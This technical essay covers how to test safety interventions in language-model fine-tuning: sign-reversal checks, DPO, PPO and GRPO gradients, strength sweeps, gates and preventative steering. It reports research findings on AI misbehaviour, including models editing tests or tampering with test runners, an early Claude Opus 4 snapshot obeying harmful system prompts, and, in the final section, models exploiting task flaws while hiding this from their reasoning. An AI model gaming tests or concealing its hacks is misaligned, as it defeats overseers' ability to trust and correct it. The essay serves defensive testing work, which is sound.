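Either mistake alone would have been obvious to anyone who read a few samples or looked at the divergence from ρ. With both mistakes, the divergence stays limited and the text reads well.

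The result was also more extreme than a gloomy version of a cheerful model. The best policy is proportional to ρ × e^(r/β) under the correct objective and to ρ × e^(−r/β) with both flips. Suppose the starting model writes a cheerful continuation 50% of the time (r = 1), a neutral one 49% of the time (r = 0) and an explicit one 1% of the time (r = −3), and β is 0.5. The correct objective raises the cheerful continuation from 50% to 88%, while the flipped one raises the explicit continuation from 1% to 88%.

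Two quick checks would have caught the two flips separately:

- Call the reward function with r = 0, K = 2 and β = 0.1. The result must be −0.2, and code that adds the KL term returns +0.2.
- Set β to zero, give one response a positive advantage and take one small update on it. The response must become more probable, and code that lowers R makes it less probable.

An end-to-end test alone would have missed the penalty's flipped sign. With the task reward switched off, code with two sign flips, one in the reward function and one in the update, lowers the divergence just as correct code does, so the tester has to check each part separately.

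Ziegler and colleagues suggested a different remedy, which was to let any labeler halt a training run that looked wrong. They modeled it on the Andon cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to stop the production line. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), labelers working alongside a run typically returned ratings within about 30 minutes, so they could stop a bad run long before it ended, although researchers can do the one-step checks before training even begins.

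### What the mirror test can see

In a sign-reversal test, the tester runs an intervention with the opposite sign and checks whether its effect reverses. They can negate the reward, swap the preferred and rejected answers in a set of comparisons, or subtract a steering direction from the model's internal activations instead of adding it.

Let e(s) be the effect at strength s, meaning the measurement at that strength minus the measurement at zero. An exact symmetry requires e(−s) = −e(s). An approximate one requires only that e(s) and e(−s) point in opposite directions. It helps to split the effect into two parts:

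- reversing part = [e(s) − e(−s)] ÷ 2
- shared part = [e(s) + e(−s)] ÷ 2

The shared part contains whatever happens regardless of the sign, such as general damage to the model. An exact symmetry leaves no shared part.

Code with the wrong sign throughout still passes the mirror test. If the correct effect is +3 at one sign and −3 at the other, the faulty code gives −3 and +3, which are also mirror images. The test would therefore have missed the effect of the 2019 bug. Every mirror test needs a second test that checks the direction once, such as a check of the update on a single response with a positive advantage.

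### Updates that reverse exactly

In a plain policy gradient, a response with reward R contributes (R − b) × ∇log π to the update, where b is the baseline, the reward that the code expected. Negating both R and b gives

(−R + b) × ∇log π = −(R − b) × ∇log π,

which is the original contribution reversed. If the tester forgets the baseline, the result is (−R − b) × ∇log π. With R = 1 and b = 0.6, the factor should change from +0.4 to −0.4, but it changes to −1.6. This mistake is easy to make when the baseline is a running average left over from ordinary rewards. Averaged over all possible responses it does no harm, because ∇log π averages to zero, but in a small batch it can swamp the comparison.

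Group-relative advantages avoid the problem because they take their baseline from the rewards themselves. Negating every reward in a group negates the mean and leaves the standard deviation alone, so

(−rᵢ + mean) ÷ standard deviation = −(rᵢ − mean) ÷ standard deviation.

Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 give one advantage of +1.73 and three of −0.58, and changing the 1 to −1 reverses the sign of each advantage. Scoring successes as 0 and failures as 1 gives the same reversed advantages, because subtracting the mean removes the added constant.

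The test detects code that weights good and bad responses differently. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) weighted them differently on purpose in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, where one variant multiplies positive advantages by ten. Under that variant, the group above would get one advantage of +17.3 and three of −0.58, while the reversed group would get one of −1.73 and three of +5.8.

A KL penalty in the loss keeps its sign when the reward's sign is reversed, so the gradients for the two signs should add up to twice the penalty's gradient instead of zero. The tester should compute both gradients on the same stored responses and compare those, not the updated weights, because weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every step under either sign.

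### Swapping preferred and rejected answers

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, does without a separate reward model and trains the policy on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it. The method can be written in terms of a scaled margin,

m = β × [log(π/π_ref) for the preferred response − log(π/π_ref) for the rejected one],

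which measures how far the policy has moved toward the preferred response since it left the reference policy. The loss for the pair is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^−m). Its gradient is

−β × σ(−m) × d, with d = ∇log π(preferred) − ∇log π(rejected).

Swapping the responses turns m into −m and d into −d, so the gradient becomes +β × σ(m) × d. Its direction always reverses, but its weight changes from σ(−m) to σ(m), and these are equal only when m is zero. Training usually starts with the policy equal to the reference, so every margin is zero, both weights are 0.5 and the two gradients are exact opposites. At a margin of 2, the weight is σ(−2) = 0.119 for the original pair and σ(2) = 0.881 for the swapped pair. The swapped pair's gradient is about seven times as large because the policy has already learned the opposite preference.

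At every margin m, the two weights add up to 1, and swapping a pair raises its loss by exactly m. For example, at a margin of 2, the loss goes from 0.127 to 2.127. A tester can check both relations on a half-trained model.

Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without the uneven weight can make the language model degenerate. That version would pass an exact mirror test at every margin, so perfect symmetry is not a merit in itself.

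Swapping also reverses everything else a model can learn from the pairs, intended or not. If the preferred answers are consistently longer, the ordinary run may teach the model to favor longer answers and the swapped run shorter ones, and the results will look like a perfect mirror image. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) shows one way to guard against this, in reward models trained on 1,000 pairs with the harmful answer marked as preferred. The researchers generated the harmful and sound answers in separate passes, so that the generator would not write them as a contrasting pair with telltale differences in style. They then evaluated the models on 799 pairs from a different generator.

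### Clipping breaks the symmetry on purpose

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, the algorithm that Ziegler and colleagues used. PPO limits how far each probability can move while the training code reuses a batch of responses. Let w be a token's importance weight, its current probability divided by the older copy's, and let A be the advantage. The token's contribution to the objective is

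min(w × A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where "clip" replaces any w outside the two limits with the nearer limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for ε. GRPO uses the same clipping.

Take ε = 0.2 and w = 1.3. If A is +1, the objective takes the smaller of 1.3 and 1.2. The result is 1.2, a constant, so the gradient is zero. If A is −1, it takes the smaller of −1.3 and −1.2. The result is −1.3, which still varies with w, so the token gets its full gradient. Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, work through every case, and with ε = 0.2 they come to this:

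| Ratio w | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.8 | Full gradient | No gradient |
| Between 0.8 and 1.2 | Full gradient | Full gradient |
| Above 1.2 | No gradient | Full gradient |

Clipping stops an update from moving a probability further from its old value once the ratio of new to old has passed a limit, but still lets the update move it back. Reversing the sign therefore gives an exact mirror image only when the ratios are within the limits, as in the first update on a fresh batch, when every ratio is 1.

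A tester who expects a mirror image at a ratio of w = 1.3 will reject correct code and may accept faulty code. If a programmer leaves out the minimum and uses the clipped term alone, both signs of the advantage give no gradient at 1.3, so the faulty code passes. A better test outside the clipping limits reverses the sign of the advantage and also reflects the ratio around 1. A ratio of 1.3 with a positive advantage and a ratio of 0.7 with a negative one must both give no gradient, while 1.3 with a negative advantage and 0.7 with a positive one must both give the full gradient.

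When w is above the upper limit, the contribution of a token with a negative advantage is unbounded. For example, it is −5 when w = 5 and A = −1. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) argues that GRPO is more exposed to this problem than PPO because its shared advantage also penalizes the useful tokens in a poor response. Reversing the rewards changes which tokens fall into this region, so a reversed run can become unstable even if the ordinary run is stable.

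### Why whole runs are only roughly symmetric

Two training runs that start with exactly opposite gradients can change a model's behavior by quite different amounts. Suppose a model with two possible responses edits the tests 12% of the time, and editing earns 1 more reward than an honest attempt in the first run and 1 less in the second. The starting gradients are +0.106 and −0.106. After 100 exact gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.1, the model edits the tests about 42% of the time in the first run and 6% in the second. The size of the gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of editing, so it grows as p rises toward one half and shrinks as p approaches zero.

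Part of this imbalance comes from measuring in percentage points. A behavior that occurs 12% of the time can fall by at most 12 points but rise by up to 88. Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), have no floor or ceiling. On that scale the two runs move by +1.69 and −0.77, so the ratio drops from about 5:1 to about 2:1.

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) uses log-odds to compare pressure in opposite directions. In its worked example, a model favors the young over the old in 60% of choices. Pressure toward the young raises this to 80%, and pressure toward the old lowers it to 55%. The shifts in log-odds are 0.98 and 0.20, so the effects remain unequal even on the log-odds scale, which has no lower limit.

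Penalizing a response doesn't specify what should replace it, as rewarding one does, so the effect of a penalty also depends on the model's existing habits. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, describe earlier work showing that a single negative update moves probability toward the alternatives the model already favors. Suppose a model edits the tests 50% of the time, tampers with the program that runs them 40% of the time and works honestly 10% of the time. One step against editing the tests, with a learning rate of 1 on the three logits, changes these shares to 30%, 59% and 11%. One step in favor of editing changes them to 70%, 23% and 8%. The changes in editing are nearly perfect mirror images, at 20 points in each direction, but the penalty reduces cheating as a whole only from 90% to 89%.

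Real training combines positive and negative updates, and Wang and colleagues warn against extending the one-step account to whole runs. They measured whether each kind of update moved the model toward the responses it would eventually give. With PPO and GRPO, negative updates mostly offset the positive ones and did not steer the model toward a stable target of their own.

The experiments by Yu and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, also suggest that rewards and penalties have different effects. Multiplying the positive advantages by ten made the model's output much less varied and did not improve on GRPO. Dividing them by ten, so that the penalties dominated, kept the output varied and made the model more likely to solve a problem within a given number of attempts, but could destabilize training.

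At high strengths, either sign can make a model incoherent. A model that writes gibberish neither edits tests nor solves tasks, so both signs may seem to reduce the unwanted behavior. The tester should also measure general ability and check whether the changes that both signs produce come from damage to the model.

### Measurements from steering

Steering provides the best evidence on sign reversal in large models, because a tester can reverse a direction without retraining the model. A steering direction, or steering vector, is a list of numbers that the tester adds to the model's activations at some layer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a standard way to compute one, which takes the average activations on responses that show a behavior and subtracts the average on responses that don't. Adding and subtracting the vector change the activations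 at that layer by equal and opposite amounts, but the later layers are nonlinear, so the effects on the model's output may not be equal and opposite.

*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) goes further and trains for opposite effects. The method learns a change to the model's weights with a coefficient of −1, 0 or +1. Its loss rewards shifts in opposite directions at −1 and +1, while other terms keep the output coherent and put the two results on opposite sides of the baseline. The training data are 800 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, "honest" or "dishonest". Clark tested the models on 1,360 moral dilemmas, along with control questions about mathematics and arbitrary preferences.

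Clark gives scores for one good example run with OLMo-3-7B-Think. On honesty questions, the scores were −0.2 at −1, 0.0 at baseline and +0.6 at +1. The table splits the reported scores into the two parts defined earlier.

| Method and questions | Effect at −1 | Effect at +1 | Reversing part | Shared part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AntiPaSTO, honesty | −0.2 | +0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| AntiPaSTO, preferences | −0.4 | +1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
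| AntiPaSTO, mathematics | −0.4 | +0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Prompting, honesty | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 | −0.7 |

Reversing AntiPaSTO's sign reverses its effect, but the effect is three times as large in one direction as in the other, even though Clark trained the method to produce opposite effects. Prompting fails the mirror test, since telling the model to be honest and telling it to be dishonest shifted the score by the same amount in the same direction. Passing the test doesn't show that a method acts only on honesty, because AntiPaSTO reversed answers to control questions about mathematics and preferences at least as strongly as answers about honesty. In the main experiment, with Gemma-3-1B, it flipped 29.9% of the answers it was meant to change and 47.0% of the control answers.

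Like the mirror test, AntiPaSTO does not establish which sign produces which behavior. Depending on the seed, +1 can mean honest or dishonest, and Clark uses a small validation set afterwards to determine which.

Clark also found that steering against a model's learned behavior often degrades its output faster than steering with it. Results from 500 runs on several models suggest that this imbalance mostly doesn't reflect stable values in the model. Only 8% of the questions showed an imbalance in the same direction across seeds. One exception was that Qwen3 models were consistently easier to steer toward dishonesty. A tester who sees an imbalance in one run should repeat the run with other seeds before looking for a deeper cause.

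Other imbalances are more regular. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) measured how often steering changed a model's output language without making the text repetitive. Steering toward English worked more often than steering away from it in all eight combinations of model and language that included English. Pairs without English showed no consistent advantage. A strong existing tendency to write in English would explain this pattern.

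A failed reversal can be good evidence about what causes an effect. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that weakly steering Gemma-2-2B-it in some directions raised its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Reversing those directions eliminated the gains or turned them into losses. If any small disturbance could help, both signs should have raised accuracy.

Swapping which of two behaviors is steered and which is measured does not show what happens when the tester subtracts a direction. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) compared the effect of steering behavior A on behavior B with the effect of steering B on A. Among pairs where both effects were statistically significant, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty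 made it less thorough.

### Reading a failure

Group-relative advantages, DPO gradients at zero margin and PPO gradients between the clipping limits should all reverse exactly when the sign is flipped. If any of them fails to reverse to within rounding error, the cause is a bug rather than the model's habits. The bug may be in the test itself, for instance if the tester forgot to negate the baseline or sampled new responses for the second gradient.

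If reversing the sign doesn't roughly reverse the effect, the tester can look for the reason by repeating the comparison with several seeds, converting percentages to log-odds, and then halving the strength. If the effect varies smoothly with the strength s and s is small, the part of the effect that reverses with the sign is roughly proportional to s, and the part that both signs share is roughly proportional to s². Halving s should then reduce parts of 0.4 and 0.2 to roughly 0.2 and 0.05. If the shared part stays at 0.2, switching the intervention on probably has a side effect that doesn't depend on its strength, such as adding an instruction to the prompt. If both signs reduce the harmful behavior equally, the stated mechanism is probably not the reason for the improvement.

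Reversing a safety intervention for a whole training run produces a less safe model, and the damage can spread beyond the behavior the intervention targets. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers built one grader that rewarded accurate answers and another that rewarded inaccurate ones. Models trained to give incorrect answers became increasingly misaligned as training went on. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports smaller effects from rewarding misbehavior. Training against refusals made every model take harmful actions more often in a test of AI agents, and rewarding reward hacking slightly increased the rate of harmful actions.

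Testers should therefore keep reversed runs small and contained. The exact tests need only a gradient, which the tester can compute and discard without updating the model. If a question requires training, the tester should use a toy model or a small language model, give it no tools or internet access, limit the number of steps in advance, and delete the weights after measuring the result.

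## Raising the strength and opening the gate

Most developers will never train with a reversed intervention, but all of them have to choose a strength. Three linked relations test that choice. Let E(λ) be the claimed effect at strength λ, measured as the improvement over ordinary training:

- At zero strength, or with the gate closed everywhere, the run must reproduce ordinary training, so E(0) = 0.
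- At a positive strength with the gate open, something must change.
- More strength must not give less of the effect. For λ₁ < λ₂ ≤ λ_max, E(λ₂) must be at least E(λ₁) minus a tolerance, where λ_max is the top of a range that the developer states in advance.

The gated penalty's reward function already had to satisfy relations like these. They are worth testing again after the reward is computed, because raising the strength can change the reward without changing how the weights are updated.

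### Off must mean ordinary training

The baseline should be the training code from before anyone added the intervention. The tester runs the old code and the new code at λ = 0 with the same seed, data and hardware, then compares the gradients on the first batch and the weights after a few updates. If the hardware makes identical runs differ slightly, running the old code twice shows how much difference to allow.

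A mismatch often comes from the random number generator. Suppose the harm scorer is a language model that samples its verdict from the same generator as the policy. At λ = 0 the penalty is zero, but the scorer still draws random numbers, so the policy's responses differ from then on. Both runs are valid, but sharing a seed no longer removes chance from the comparison. Giving the scorer its own generator solves this.

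Setting the strength to zero and closing the gate are separate ways to turn the intervention off, so the tester should try each one alone, for example λ = 10 with every gate closed, then λ = 0 with the gates open. If only one of the two runs differs from ordinary training, the fault is probably in the code for the method used in that run.

### A dataset that never arrived

An intervention that consists of extra training data can fail the on/off check simply because the data was left out. In its May 2025 system card for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic disclosed that it had mistakenly omitted the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. (System prompts are instructions that a developer places at the start of a conversation.) Early snapshots of Claude Opus 4 often obeyed such prompts. When instructed to run a medical advice app that sold sham products, they complied in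 almost every case. Outside evaluators advised against deploying an early snapshot, and Anthropic attributed their findings largely, but not entirely, to this weakness.

Anthropic found the omission while investigating the behavior. It does not think the missing dataset was the only cause, and fixing the problem took several changes to fine-tuning, so including the dataset might not have been enough to prevent the behavior.

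A tester can detect an omitted dataset without training a model. If the dataset should supply one example in every thousand, the first 10,000 examples should contain about ten, and the chance of seeing none is about 0.00005. The tester should count the examples in the batches used to compute the loss, because a filter can drop a dataset that the configuration file lists.

### A strength setting that does nothing

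The group-relative advantage can cancel the strength of a penalty completely, for the same reason that a tiny leak from the reasoning could count as much as a large one. Suppose four responses to a task all earn a task reward of 1, and a monitor flags one of them, which costs it λ. The group's mean is 1 − λ/4 and the standard deviation is √3 × λ/4, so λ drops out:

(−3λ/4) ÷ (√3λ/4) = −1.73 and (λ/4) ÷ (√3λ/4) = +0.58.

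Penalties of 0.01 and 10 therefore produce the same update. If the code divides by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation, the advantages are −1.5 and +0.5, also at every strength. The table compares this group's advantages, calculated from the formula, with those of the earlier group, in which A solves the task, B passes by editing the tests and is flagged, and C and D fail.

| λ | Equal task rewards: flagged response | Equal task rewards: the others | Mixed group: A | Mixed group: B, flagged | Mixed group: C and D |
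| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | −1.73 | +0.58 | +1.01 | +0.99 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | −1.73 | +0.58 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 10 | −1.73 | +0.58 | +0.74 | −1.72 | +0.49 |

In the group with equal task rewards, all three relations hold. Zero strength gives advantages of zero (provided that the code handles a standard deviation of zero), a strength of 0.01 changes them, and they never shrink as λ rises. The tester needs a stricter relation, which requires two different positive strengths to give different updates. Testing the reward function would not reveal the problem either, because it correctly returns 0.99 and −9 for the flagged response. The test that reveals it with the least effort is a single call to the function that turns a group's rewards into advantages.

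In the mixed group, λ does have an effect, but part of it is unwanted. At λ = 10, the two failed responses have a positive advantage, so the update reinforces failing. A's advantage exceeds theirs by 0.25, down from about 2, because the penalty increases the standard deviation that also divides the task reward.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses per prompt, the normalized advantage keeps only the sign of the reward difference. The strength then matters only where it changes which response scores higher. The same paper offers some support for relying on small calculations like these. It computed numerically where training with normalization should settle for a reward that encouraged varied answers, and trained 9-billion-parameter models ended within 0.01 of the prediction.

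The cancellation has also ruined real training runs. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained Qwen3 models as agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and added a small reward for correctly predicting the next observation. The reward was meant to speed up learning, not to improve safety, but the arithmetic is the same. When every attempt in a group failed, only the small extra reward and a penalty for invalid actions distinguished them, and normalization scaled their effect up to full size. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the largest advantages were between 7 and 9 in all three runs, with no trend. Advantages could exceed 1.73 because the code pooled up to 200 steps in each group. The agents learned to stay where everything was predictable, and they finished with success rates of 0% or 1%, against 49.5% for the baseline.

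Removing the division by the standard deviation while keeping the prediction reward raised success from 1% to 51.6%. Most of these results come from single runs, but this increase is far larger than the noise Wang measured.

One of Wang's runs also shows why the zero-strength check needs a run that never had the intervention, rather than one whose strength has fallen to zero. In that run, the coefficient fell gradually to zero, but the agent had already begun to collapse and did not recover in about 30 steps of what was effectively ordinary training.

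The optimizer can also cancel the effect of changing the strength λ. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each weight's average gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. If λ multiplies the entire loss, it scales both quantities equally and cancels out. The gradient is then a thousand times larger at λ = 10 than at λ = 0.01, but the weights change by practically the same amount. A tester has to compare weight updates, not only gradients, to notice this.

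### Restoring the effect of the strength

Leaving out the division makes the flagged response's advantage −0.75λ in the group with equal task rewards. But according to *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), the division works as an adaptive step size, so a developer who removes it may have to retune the learning rate.

Another repair normalizes the task reward and the penalty separately and then combines them. The flagged response's advantage becomes −1.73λ, which depends on λ, as it should, but not on how bad the response was. If only one response in a group has a nonzero harm score, its advantage is the same whether that score is 0.01 or 0.8, because the division cancels the score. In Wang's experiments, separate normalization prevented the collapse, but success was 31.2% in one run and 42.2% in another, both below the baseline.

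A third option is to normalize only the task reward and then subtract λ times the difference between each harm score and the group's average, much as Yao and colleagues did with the KL penalty. This preserves the effect of both λ and the harm score. Whichever fix the developer chooses, the advantage function should pass two tests, one that doubles λ and one that doubles the harm scores.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that adjusts the strength automatically, raising the weight on a constraint while the model violates it and lowering the weight once the model complies. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan routes for a car, with a target of staying within the drivable area 99% of the time. When the code combined the rewards before normalizing them, the weight on this constraint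 rose nearly to its maximum, but the model still missed the target, while its progress along the route kept increasing for much of training. When the code normalized the rewards separately, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps. It ended at 92.8%, compared with 88.7% for the other version, both below the target.

Girgis and colleagues found the opposite distortion in a simple grid world. The weights on two constraints stayed small, but their influence was much larger after normalization. The agent almost entirely stopped violating either constraint, although the targets allowed a 1% violation rate. The value of λ in a configuration file therefore doesn't reliably show how strongly the penalty acts. Logging the penalty's share of the advantage is more informative.

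### Checking a whole sweep

A sweep means training or running the model at several strengths of the intervention and examining the resulting curve. Software for such checks exists outside safety training. FLTest, a tool for federated learning (in which many devices train one model without pooling their data), varies one parameter and checks that a measurement never falls, or never rises, by more than a set tolerance from one parameter value to the next. In one example in its documentation, increasing privacy noise must not raise accuracy by more than 0.05.

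This rule has two weaknesses. As with the gated penalty, a strength that has no effect passes. A measurement that moves 0.04 in the wrong direction at each of three steps, 0.12 in total, also passes. Also comparing the two ends of the sweep catches both problems.

### Preventative steering

Preventative steering is a good case for a sweep because its strength is a single number and researchers have published several curves. A developer wants to fine-tune a model on data that would also teach it a bad trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). During fine-tuning, the developer adds a steering vector for that trait to the model's activations. The vector already supplies the trait, so there is less training pressure to build it into the weights. After training, the developer removes the vector.

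Suppose fitting the data requires a trait level of 1, to which the weights contribute w and the vector contributes c. Training then moves w to 1 − c, the level that remains once the vector is removed, so raising the vector's strength should leave less of the trait.

| Version of the code | Trait level after training |
| --- | --- |
| Correct | 1 − c, falls as c rises |
| Subtracts the vector by mistake | 1 + c, rises with c |
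| Never removes the vector | 1 at every c |

Real models are not linear, but the tester can still look for this pattern. A rising curve suggests a wrong sign, and a flat one suggests that the vector is still there at evaluation. Inoculation prompts, which elicit the trait with an instruction instead of a vector, should also work better the more strongly they elicit it.

In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts newer than its training data. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93%, but the model also made things up more often. Preventative steering with a coefficient of 1.25 brought the rate of made-up answers back to its original level and left accuracy on the new facts at 79%. Subtracting the vector while the model was in use required a coefficient of 2 for the same reduction,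 and accuracy fell to 37%. Scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, hardly changed under preventative steering.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (November 2026) tested whether the method also leaves safety unchanged. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on data that teach either sycophancy or hallucination, using steering coefficients from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. At 0, which is plain fine-tuning, every model had a trait level of 89–100%. The table gives the trait level at the highest coefficient and the share of harmful HarmBench requests that succeeded.

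| Trait | Model | Trait level at 3 | Attack success at 0 | Attack success at 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination | Llama 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Hallucination | Qwen 7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Hallucination | Qwen 14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |
| Sycophancy | Llama 8B | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen 7B | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen 14B | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |

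The hallucination vector's side effect was larger than its intended effect. Llama's hallucination level fell by about 5 points at most, while attack success fell by 39. Most of the change in attack success came at coefficients up to 1.25, where hallucination was still above 96% on every model. Tang and colleagues raise the possibility that fine-tuning on the hallucination data weakens refusals and the steering counteracts this.

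With the sycophancy vector, the safety benchmarks gave conflicting results. On the larger Qwen model, HarmBench showed no change overall, StrongREJECT improved, falling from 67% to 61%, and XSTest worsened, with compliance with unsafe requests rising from 42% to 59%. MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points within any sweep and the text stayed coherent, so a developer who tracked only general ability would have missed these changes.

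One curve, Llama's attack success under the hallucination vector, fell to a minimum of 14.5% at a coefficient of 2.25 and then rose to 22.0%. Tang and colleagues caution that each point comes from a single run, the sweep is coarse and they give no confidence intervals, which limits any claim about the shape of the curves.

A coefficient of 1.25 eliminated the extra hallucination in one experiment and barely reduced it in the other. The experiments used different training data, and Chen and Arditi applied the vector at all layers, whereas Tang and colleagues applied it at one. A developer therefore can't apply a range from one setup to another without measuring it again.

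### When more steering gives less

Steering a model while it is in use produces a differently shaped curve. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, from personality traits and deception to imitations of famous scientists, with coefficients from 1 to 20. As the coefficient rose, the trait generally became stronger, peaked at a low or moderate value and then weakened. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at high coefficients. A minority of behaviors, mostly related to formatting, kept benefiting from stronger steering.

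The contrast with the flat coherence in Tang and colleagues' sweeps makes sense, because in preventative steering the vector is no longer there when the model answers. Steering during use disturbs every answer, and a judge can hardly detect a personality trait in incoherent text. The measurement may also matter, because a word can become more frequent even as the answer around it becomes incoherent. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) tracked how probable the target concept was in the output and found an S-shaped curve, which rises and levels off without turning down.

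Bas and Novak also found that, for a vegan persona, vectors computed from more examples worked best at higher coefficients. A developer who recomputes a vector with more data should therefore expect the usable range of strengths to shift. To avoid choosing the range to fit the result, the developer can define it beforehand using another measurement, for instance as all strengths at which coherence stays within five points of its value at zero strength.

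### How often a gate acts, and how strongly

A gate has at least two settings of its own. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, provide a clear example, although their aim is stable preference training rather than safety as such. DPO can raise the preferred response relative to the rejected one while making both less probable. In their runs with Pythia-410M, a small language model, ordinary DPO lowered the log probability of preferred responses by 11.9 and of rejected ones by 26.35. Their method, Gate-DPO, eases off once a rejected response is already improbable. It multiplies the rejected response's part of the margin by

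g = σ(α × (s − τ)),

where s measures how probable the rejected response is. One version of s is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and another is a low percentile of them. The threshold τ sets where the gate starts to act and α sets how sharply. When g is 1, the method is ordinary DPO, so the intervention acts where g is small.

To recover ordinary DPO for the zero-strength check, the tester has to set g to 1 directly or use a threshold far below zero, such as τ = −1 with α = 50. Setting α to zero does not work because it makes g equal to 0.5 for every response, which halves the rejected term everywhere. Setting τ to zero also fails because g is still 0.5 for the least probable responses.

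Mouiche and Bahi varied both τ and α. With the geometric mean, the gain in the preferred response's log probability rose from 3.50 at τ = 0.10 to 5.13 at 0.15 and 5.79 at 0.20. Ordinary DPO lowered that log probability by 4.84 in the same experiment. Varying α from 10 to 90 changed the result by less than 0.6, and the gate still acted on about 40% of examples. In this range, how often the gate acts mattered much more than how sharply it switches.

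However, a gate that acts on more examples may still remove less of the rejected term from each one. Since s can't be negative, g never falls below σ(−ατ), which at the default settings is 0.7% for the geometric mean and 43.8% for the low percentile. The percentile gate acted on more examples (47%) but could remove at most about 56% of the rejected term, while the geometric-mean gate could remove nearly all of it. A log should therefore record both the share of examples on which the gate acts and the average value of g on them.

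Mouiche and Bahi report that the percentile gate succeeded at every threshold they tried, from 0.001 to 0.01. The floor falls only from 49% to 38% over that range, so they tested the gate's robustness only across moderately strong settings and never came close to switching it off.

Mouiche and Bahi also measured how much of the learning signal fades during training. A higher threshold should reduce the fading, and with the geometric mean, the fading fell from 34.2% at τ = 0.001 to 24.0% at τ = 0.15. The rank correlation between threshold and fading was −0.94 across six thresholds, which means one neighboring pair was out of order, so a monotonicity check with no tolerance would have rejected this sweep.

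A gate can also change the gradient on a term it doesn't multiply. Suppose β is 0.1, the preferred response's log probability has not changed, and the rejected response's has fallen by 20. Ordinary DPO gives both responses a gradient weight of 0.012. With g = 0.1, the rejected response's weight drops to 0.0045, but the preferred response's weight rises to 0.045, because the gate shrinks the margin and a smaller margin produces a larger gradient. Mouiche and Bahi count this as a benefit. Still, a gradient test on one pair would disprove a claim that the gate affects only rejected responses.

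The position of the gate in the formula matters too. One variant of DPO pulls the rejected response's log ratio Δ toward a target of −5. Multiplying the squared error by the gate, as in g × (Δ + 5)², weakens the pull without changing the target. If the gate goes inside the square, as in (gΔ + 5)², the target becomes −5/g. At g = 0.5 that is −10, so the gate pushes the log ratio further down when it should be weakening the pull. A test can catch this error by checking that the gradient of this term at Δ = −5 is zero for every value of g, which is true only when the gate is outside the square.

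### Gates that route the gradient

Gradient routing uses a gate to control where in the network the model learns something. The talk *Gradient Routing*, published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes how the method confines chosen capabilities to parts of the network that developers pick in advance and can later switch off. If the gate sends all learning from an example to one region, the gradient for every weight outside that region must be exactly zero. Developers can check this with a single backward pass.

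It is harder to tell whether the gate picks the right examples. Suppose 100 of 1,000 solutions cheat, and the gate flags 80 of them along with 45 of the 900 honest ones. The gate acts on 12.5% of solutions, close to the 10% that cheat, but more than a third of the solutions it flags are honest, and the 20 cheating solutions it misses still train the rest of the network. A tester needs a labeled sample to find these errors.

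*Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* tried using steering vectors as the gate and found them too imprecise to reliably tell cheating from honest solutions in realistic settings. It also used the vectors to initialize a small add-on network, which then absorbed much of the cheating. This suppressed about 63% of the cheating, while earlier methods that relied on labeled examples suppressed nearly all of it.

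### A side effect on the reasoning

Some side effects show up only in the model's reasoning. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute reported preliminary evidence of one in June 2026. They trained models on very hard programming tasks with three exploitable flaws, told the models about the flaws and asked them not to use them. The models learned to exploit the flaws anyway. Without a KL penalty, Olmo-32B usually described the hack in its reasoning. With the penalty, it more often hacked without saying so, in all three seeds. In the single seed of Qwen-2.5-32B, the share of such unfaithful reasoning rose from about 70% without the penalty to nearly 100% with it.

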